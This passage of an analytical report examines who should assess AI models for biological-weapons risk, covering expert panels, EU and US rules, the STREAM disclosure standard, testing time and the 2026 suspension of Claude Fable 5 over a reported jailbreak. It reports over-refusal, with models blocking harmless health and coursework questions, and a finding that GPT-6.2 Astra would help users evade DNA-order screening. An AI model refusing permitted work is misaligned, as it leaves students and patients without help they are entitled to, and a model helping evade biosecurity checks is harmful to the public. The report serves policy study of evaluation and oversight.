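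Kaelber thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. He thinks the tools can't invent a virus from nothing, or make one without a trained technician and the right supplies. Almost 20 years ago, as a 19-year-old laboratory intern, he produced live poliovirus from a sample of DNA in a few weeks. He says tens of thousands of workers have the necessary skills, although some viruses are far harder to make than others. He thinks the best place to intervene is the sale of synthetic DNA, because it is the only necessary purchase that points to a particular virus.

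Kaelber's account is more useful than Wilke's to a company that has to decide about known threats, but he may underestimate the risk from chatbots. He cites the laboratory trial as evidence that language models didn't help novices enough to matter, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. His own experience has limits too, since an intern in a working laboratory has colleagues and equipment that a lone attacker wouldn't have.

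The critics disagree about which barrier matters most, and they tend to find it in the part of the work they know best.

| Critic | Relevant experience | Main barrier | Where the argument applies best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilke | Designing proteins and viruses by computer | Biological trade-offs and missing basic science | New viruses |
| eurydicelives | Not stated; argues from laboratory practice | Materials, equipment, time and secrecy | Amateurs |
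| Lentzos and colleagues | Work on biological disarmament | Skill in handling living organisms | Weapons meant to cause mass casualties |
| Kaelber | Designing viruses and growing them | Synthetic DNA and trained hands | Altered versions of known viruses |

People understandably rate their own field as the hard one, because they have seen how often the work fails, and they may still be right. An attack has to succeed at every step, so a specialist who shows that one step is impossible rules out every attack that depends on it, even without knowing anything about the other steps. A warning is harder to establish, because someone who shows that design has become easy still needs evidence about growing and releasing the virus, and about whether anyone would try.

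Wilke's expertise is enough to challenge a claim that AI will soon design a far deadlier virus, but not to dismiss a company's High classification, because an attacker could copy a known virus without designing a new one. Skill at growing viruses is more relevant to that risk, and knowledge of attackers is even more relevant when a company estimates how often anyone would attempt such an attack. None of the critics in the table claims all three kinds of knowledge, and it would be odd to expect a single assessor to have them.

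Credentials can mislead in other ways. The anonymous biologist says that people who don't grasp the basics of a specialised field should have no say in how to regulate it, a rule that sits awkwardly with the biologist's own description as a nonprofessional. The rule would also exclude some useful people. Steph Guerra of RAND says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she did her doctorate in cancer research, then worked on policy at the White House and went to NIST, where she built up the US government's capacity to test AI models. A company that wanted only virologists would pass her over, although few virologists have run such tests. She now works on a team with biologists, AI engineers and policy analysts.

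Kaelber, like Endy, thinks the pivotal tools are specialised programs that predict how proteins fold, how drugs bind or how a virus might evade immunity. Small teams can build these with a fraction of a leading AI company's resources. He concludes that slowing down the leading chatbots, or protecting them better, might prevent cyberattacks but probably wouldn't prevent biological threats. This objection is separate from the question of who the companies employ. If he is right, their assessments could be accurate and still miss much of the risk. But if chatbots can operate these tools, the companies can address some of that risk.

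### The cost to legitimate research

Safeguards based on these assessments also affect people with no interest in weapons. The anonymous biologist says that Claude Fable 5, when first released, blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that even a history of interest in biology could plausibly lead to refusals. In the same post, the biologist warns that such restrictions could hold back new treatments if governments made them compulsory.

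The post gives no figures, but the complaint is believable because SecureBio, which tracks refusals, found that one Anthropic model at first answered well under half of the harmless prompts.

A filter that judges requests by their scientific content may not be able to tell safe work from dangerous work. Kaelber gives the example of Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that also contributed to OpenAI's tests. Dyno used AI to redesign the protein coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry DNA into the brain. In humanised mice, the virus reached 94% of neurons, and doctors might one day treat Huntington's disease this way. Kaelber calls the work safe but says that someone could similarly change which organ or species another virus targets.

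The problem is worse if few users mean harm, because even an accurate filter would then stop mostly legitimate users. Suppose, for illustration, that one biology user in 10,000 means harm, and that a filter stops 95% of those users and wrongly stops 5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would stop 95 who meant harm and about 50,000 who didn't, or more than 500 legitimate users for each dangerous one. That could still be worth it if the filter prevented an epidemic and delayed each legitimate user by a few minutes. It would not be worth it if the users who meant harm could get the same help elsewhere, or if the filter stopped a research group from working for months.

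The companies have responded by varying who gets access to what. OpenAI lets approved organisations use GPT-Rosalind-6, which refused far fewer questions than GPT-6 Astra on a biological threat test. Anthropic has offered users an older model when Claude refuses a question, so a blocked question may still get an answer. The model SecureBio tracked answered more of the harmless prompts later on, so Anthropic may also have relaxed some of its restrictions.

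Approved access suits drug companies and university laboratories, which can show who they are and what they work on. Students with coursework questions and patients reading about a diagnosis have no institution to vouch for them, so their access depends on how well the ordinary filter separates routine biology from dangerous biology. Biologists who know what students and doctors normally ask could help a company set that filter more precisely.

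## What a sound assessment would require

To answer its critics, a company would need different scientists at different stages, and it would have to let some of them disagree with it in public. The table shows one version of good practice. Its numbers are judgements that don't come from any law or standard, and a company with a weak model could reasonably do less.

| Stage | Experts | How many, and who picks them | Access | Right to dissent and publish |
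|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Bench scientists, weapons specialists, epidemiologists, people who have taught beginners | About ten, with at least two of each kind; a government nominates those with clearance | The full scenarios | A written minority view that reaches the decision-makers |
| Tests | Bench scientists in each field tested, including chemistry | Two to write each set of questions, two others to check it, 30 or more to set a baseline; an outside test-maker picks them | Questions, marking scheme, software settings, sample answers | Freedom to publish errors, without the dangerous questions |
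| Probing | Scientists who work on the most relevant agents, and someone who understands attackers | Three or more per subject; the assessor picks them | A version that doesn't refuse, for about four weeks | Their own report, minus hazards and trade secrets |
| Trials | Bench scientists, statisticians, blinded graders | Three graders per answer; an independent research group picks them | The strongest available model, without safeguards | Publication whatever the result |
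| Decision | At least one bench scientist, one weapons specialist and one expert in testing models | Three to five; the board or a government body picks them | All the evidence on capabilities and safeguards | Written dissent to the board, and a public note that someone dissented |

The threat model needs the widest mix of people, because a mistake there affects everything that follows. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University recommends a similar order of work to the US government's testers: rank the outcomes that matter most, identify the abilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. Epidemiologists can help with the ranking. The group should also include people who have taught beginners, because the virologists who forecast the results of the 153-person laboratory trial and the researchers who designed it both greatly overestimated how well novices would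 do.

The number of experts matters most when a company uses their scores to set a threshold. If 12 scientists take a test and the company sets its pass mark at the 80th percentile, the pass mark is roughly the third-best score, and replacing two of the strongest scientists could change it a lot. With 30 scientists, it is roughly the seventh-best score, and replacing two would usually change it less because scores near that rank tend to be closer together.

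A similar calculation applies to graders. If the marks of any two graders correlate at r, the average mark of k graders should correlate with the average of another, equally good panel of k at

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, this gives 0.5 for one grader, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. Three is a sensible minimum because the second and third graders together add more than the next seven.

In the table, outside experts have a right to dissent at the decision stage but no veto. A veto would give a company a strong reason to choose agreeable experts. Scientists with a veto would also have to weigh benefits and commercial consequences that they may know little about. Recorded dissent constrains the company much less, and at OpenAI it could reach a board that can reverse the decision.

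### What the rules already require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on evaluators. Companies sign it voluntarily, but the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act are binding. Every signatory to the code's safety and security chapter must assess four risks, including CBRN risk.

Under that chapter, the teams that test models must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A person qualifies by having a doctorate or equivalent research experience related to the risk, having designed a well-regarded test for it, or having done three years of applied work in a relevant field. A virologist would qualify, but so would a biosecurity analyst who has never worked in a laboratory. A company could therefore comply with the code using a team that knows little about why experiments fail.

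Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience testing models. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could matter for chemical and nuclear weapons, where few outsiders have both.

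American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that could help people make CBRN weapons. Large developers must publish a safety framework and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. They don't have to use outside evaluators, and the law sets no qualifications for those they do use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes much the same approach. SB 53 also protects employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger, but it probably wouldn't protect a virologist hired for a week's testing.

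Two other Californian bills dealt with who checks AI systems. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 would have had AI auditors register with a state agency. Neither seems to have specifically required biologists. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, Virginia's legislature told a commission in 2026 to study a similar scheme, in which companies would volunteer their systems for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

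If a company promises in its framework to consult outside experts, an auditor with no background in biology can confirm from contracts and minutes that it did. But the auditor can't tell whether the experts gave good advice or whether the company understood it. A law that requires only an audit will therefore mostly catch broken promises. It would also have to require review by someone who can recognise a bad threat model if it is to catch those too.

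#### Proposals for mandatory testing

Several proposals would go further. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas, including biological weapons. The value of that testing would depend largely on who counted as qualified.

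SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys. Under its proposal, companies that submit their models for testing and fix the problems would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio points out that companies often define the scope of outside tests themselves, and that no rule requires them to act on the findings. SecureBio tests models itself, so it would gain from such a requirement, but both complaints fit the public record.

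The legal protection is the part most likely to go wrong. A company could gain a defence against lawsuits with very little effort if it were allowed to choose an easy test. The evaluator would need to set the scope of the test, and the protection would have to lapse if the company ignored a serious finding.

### What STREAM would have companies disclose

Outsiders can check a company's use of experts only if the company describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes the most specific standard for what to describe. The standard has 28 items and was revised after comments from 23 outside experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A model report earns one point for meeting an item in full, half a point for meeting the minimum, and otherwise nothing. The table covers the items that concern experts, with a few closely related ones combined.

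| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or marking scheme | Qualifications and affiliations of its writers, or the name and makers of a public benchmark | Whether anyone checked it, and how |
| Human graders | Their qualifications and affiliations | How many there were, and how the company recruited them |
| Grading process | What the instructions were, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
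| Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A statistic, or a reason for not giving one |
| Automated marking | Whether anyone checked it against human experts, and who they were | The level of agreement, or a reason for not checking |
| Human scores for comparison | Number of people, their fields, and their education or experience | How the company recruited them |
| Conditions for those people | Time allowed and resources available | How the company motivated them, and how long they took |
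| No human scores | A reason, and another reference point, such as a survey of experts | Details that support the reason, why the reference point is valid, and the main doubts about it |
| Time before release | Some statement of how long the safety team had to consider the results | A rough figure |
| Disagreement | Whether any notable doubt or dispute arose | What it was, and how the company dealt with it |

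STREAM includes a model answer for every item, and these invented examples set a higher standard than the items do. In one, 15 experts with doctorates provide the human scores. Six are microbiologists and two are virologists, and the company acknowledges that 13 of the 15 work in the United States. In another, eight biosecurity experts revise their suggested pass marks over three rounds until they agree. In the example on disagreement, three of eight safety staff dispute the risk rating. A panel of three outside experts then splits two to one, and the chief executive hears both sides.

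That last example is the closest STREAM comes to a right to dissent, and it is only an example. To earn the point, a company has to disclose a dispute but doesn't have to give the losing side any particular rights. There is also a gap at the first stage, where a company must state what kinds of attacker and misuse its threat model covers but doesn't have to state who wrote it.

The standard also measures only how well a company reports its tests, as its authors stress. A company that consulted the wrong people could still earn full marks by reporting clearly whom it consulted, although readers would then be able to see the mistake.

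#### GPT-6 Astra's system card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does fairly well on human scores. For three of the tests for its High threshold, OpenAI reports how many scientists took each test and describes them as virologists or other biologists with doctorates. That should earn at least half a point per test. The other half point is for explaining how the scientists were recruited. This matters for the smallest group, because twelve people from one laboratory might all have learned to do the work the same way.

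The card also includes some of what STREAM requires about question writers, such as their qualifications for one test and Gryphon Scientific's role in another. When a company and an outsider build a test together, the company must also state its own role. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many people wrote the questions, but this wouldn't lower its mark because STREAM doesn't require that number.

For three of the tests for the Critical threshold, OpenAI had no human scores and relied partly on its survey of 14 outside experts. STREAM accepts this as an alternative if the company describes the method, and OpenAI partly meets the requirements for the full point by acknowledging that the pass marks are preliminary. STREAM's minimum doesn't clearly require a company to disclose the experts' fields or how closely they agreed, and OpenAI discloses neither.

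Those omissions could matter more than anything else in the card. If the experts' suggested pass marks had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, for example, the 95% interval around the average of all 14 would extend about 9 points on either side. If Astra fell short of a pass mark by less than that, its classification might depend on which 14 experts answered the survey.

STREAM's items on human graders don't apply to multiple-choice tests or automated marking. They are more relevant to Anthropic's 2025 trial of plans for acquiring a bioweapon, but Anthropic's post gives so little information about the graders that it would probably score zero on those items. Although STREAM is designed for written tests and offers only preliminary advice on trials, it mentions this trial as valuable evidence that would be worth less if outsiders couldn't examine the method.

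STREAM requires a card to satisfy all 28 items to be sufficient for independent scrutiny, so getting a half point on a single item is enough to fall short. It also counts only what is in the card itself. If SecureBio publishes the details of a test on its own website and the company doesn't repeat them in the card, the company gets no credit. This rule prevents a company from scattering the evidence over a dozen documents that few people will read together.

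### Secrecy and peer review

Scientists normally check one another's work by reading it, but some details of biological weapons assessments are dangerous to publish. STREAM suggests that a company either publish a sample question with the dangerous parts redacted, or show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

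Redaction takes little effort, but it limits what reviewers can check. The paper's sample question hides the pathogen and the steps of the procedure but shows the length of each hidden passage and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. A virologist could tell from this that the task was demanding, but not whether the official answer was right. Outside biologists worry most about wrong answers and badly chosen tasks, so somebody has to read the unredacted question.

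Scientists don't need a security clearance to review most biological tests. The test questions are private but not classified, so a confidentiality agreement and a secure computer would be enough. Reviewers do need clearance for nuclear tests and for threat models that use intelligence about real groups. Cleared reviewers can rarely explain their reasons in public, so it would make sense to use them only for classified material and let a much larger group of scientists review the rest.

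The reviewers' public statement also has to be specific. A useful statement would give the number of reviewers and their fields, the share of questions they read, how many errors they found, and whether any of them disagreed with the company's conclusion. "Independent experts reviewed our tests" is almost worthless on its own. Publishing these details would not help an attacker.

Confidentiality agreements could be narrower too. David Relman's agreement kept him from naming the company whose chatbot he tested. An agreement that covered only hazardous details and trade secrets would have let him tell the public which model worried him and why he thought the added protections were insufficient.

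### Who pays the reviewers

Company funding is a problem mainly when the company also chooses who receives it. STREAM cites the tobacco industry, which funded sympathetic scientists for decades, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Because the tobacco companies could choose which scientists to fund, they didn't have to bribe anyone to change a result. An AI company that hires its own evaluators can also choose sympathetic ones, even if it never does so consciously.

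SecureBio's rules address the most direct conflict of interest by never tying payment to the result, but they can't remove the assessor's interest in being hired again. To address that, companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else, perhaps a government institute, could assign the assessor. Contracts that cover several models would also help, since an assessor could then report bad news about the first model without losing the work on the second. But assignment works only if there are several qualified assessors to choose from, and there are few in biology.

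Governments can also employ the scientists directly. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, is to receive an additional £120 million. Scientists paid by a government avoid the commercial conflict of interest, but they still depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and a company can refuse if the law doesn't require it to share them.

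#### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The same funding package, announced in late October 2026, included a new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the government announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement mentions no role in testing companies' models before release, and no power to demand access or delay a release.

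The government is putting £100 million into the lab. A further £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures brings the wider initiative to £165 million, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million in model credits and computing power rather than cash. Both will also provide access to some of their most capable models, and Anthropic will provide technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will collaborate on research.

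The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and the third sector. The government hasn't announced how many people the lab will employ, and the committee members' names are still to come.

There is nothing wrong with AI companies supporting vaccine research, but the arrangement would become awkward if the lab later judged their models. The companies have promised a contribution with up to twice the face value of the government's, and they would supply the lab's main tools. The lab could still lend its biologists to the AI Security Institute, which has experience testing models. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a pattern in British policy of creating separate institutions for different aspects of AI. That separation is useful here if it keeps the people who test the models from relying on the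 companies' credits.

### More time for testing

The EU code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time to design, run and analyse most evaluations. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about six working days in April 2026, and to GPT-6.2 Astra for about 15, including time to write the report. These periods aren't a strict test of compliance, since the code also covers a company's own work, but they suggest that outside biologists get less time than the code's drafters had in mind.

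How much time assessors need with a model depends on the question. SecureBio needed four days with GPT-6.2 Astra to find that the model would help people evade checks on DNA orders. Finding the limits of a model's knowledge of virology takes longer, and a controlled laboratory trial takes months.

A company could start outside testing on an earlier version of the model. STREAM allows this but requires the report to estimate how far the tested version differs from the released one. The company could also release the model to a small group first and widen access only after the biologists have finished. Both options are less burdensome than holding back a finished model, though the second helps only if the company is willing to stop at the small group.

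#### Embedded evaluators

A third way to gain time is to have outside evaluators work inside the company before a model is finished. On September 12, 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to having them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could read the threat model in draft, see tests that the company later drops, and hear staff disagree. A tester who gets access a few weeks before release sees little of this. But people who work beside a team for a year tend to pick up its assumptions, and they may become reluctant to embarrass colleagues they like. Fixed-term appointments, a salary from the evaluator's own organisation, and a right to publish without the company's approval would help.

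The promise means little for biology unless some of the evaluators understand biology. But a resident virologist might have nothing to do for much of the year, and the questions that came up might concern bacteria or toxins. Embedding someone who knows how to test models would probably work better, if that person had a list of specialists who have already signed agreements and can look at a problem within a day or two.

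### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government decided that a released model was too dangerous for foreigners to use, and it had no agreed review body to consult. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported.

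A cybersecurity risk, not a biological one, prompted the order. Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, those safeguards limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SecureBio writes that the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Just Security notes that The Wall Street Journal traced the order to concerns Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models on the market carried the same risks.

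Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law on export controls. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power for chips going to China, but never so broadly.

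The government had earlier given up one source of evidence when President Trump rescinded a 2023 executive order in January 2025. That order had included a plan for the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' red teaming. Trump signed a new order on June 2, 2026, ten days before the suspension, but it only set up a framework for voluntary oversight.

The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic added filters for harmful cybersecurity requests and promised the government access to models before release. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the company also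 began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. AEI, a think tank, complains that Anthropic has described the technical changes only vaguely.

#### If the concern had been biological

Eighteen days was long enough to settle an argument about software. Someone who claims to have found a jailbreak for hacking can run it, and a security engineer can see whether the code works. If the claim had been that Fable 5 would explain how to make a pathogen, nobody could have safely tested the instructions by following them, so officials would have needed a bench scientist, a biosecurity analyst and a weapons specialist to judge the answers. SecureBio says danger in biology is likely to increase gradually, with no single result marking the moment when a model becomes dangerous.

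A government could prepare for this cheaply. It could name the body that decides, which in the United States might be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and keep a list of scientists who have agreed to be on call. It could also settle in advance what evidence justifies a temporary suspension. A reasonable minimum would require two people to have independently reproduced the jailbreak and a qualified scientist to have found the answers more useful than those from other public models. The body could publish a summary of its reasons afterwards.

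Without such a plan, officials may go too far in the other direction. According to Lawfare, after Mythos, Kevin Hassett, then director of the White House National Economic Council, called for companies to prove their models safe before release, as drug makers must. But drug trials measure an agreed outcome, such as whether patients recover, and biologists haven't agreed on an equivalent for AI models. Until they do, a licensing office would have to rely on the same disputed tests that companies use now.

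Suspension also works only for models that a company runs on its own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. For those models, any consultation with biologists has to happen before release.

In a biological case, some of the people best able to judge whether the model was dangerous would also have lost access to it under the June order. The order barred all foreign nationals, which would include staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and any foreign virologist at an American university.
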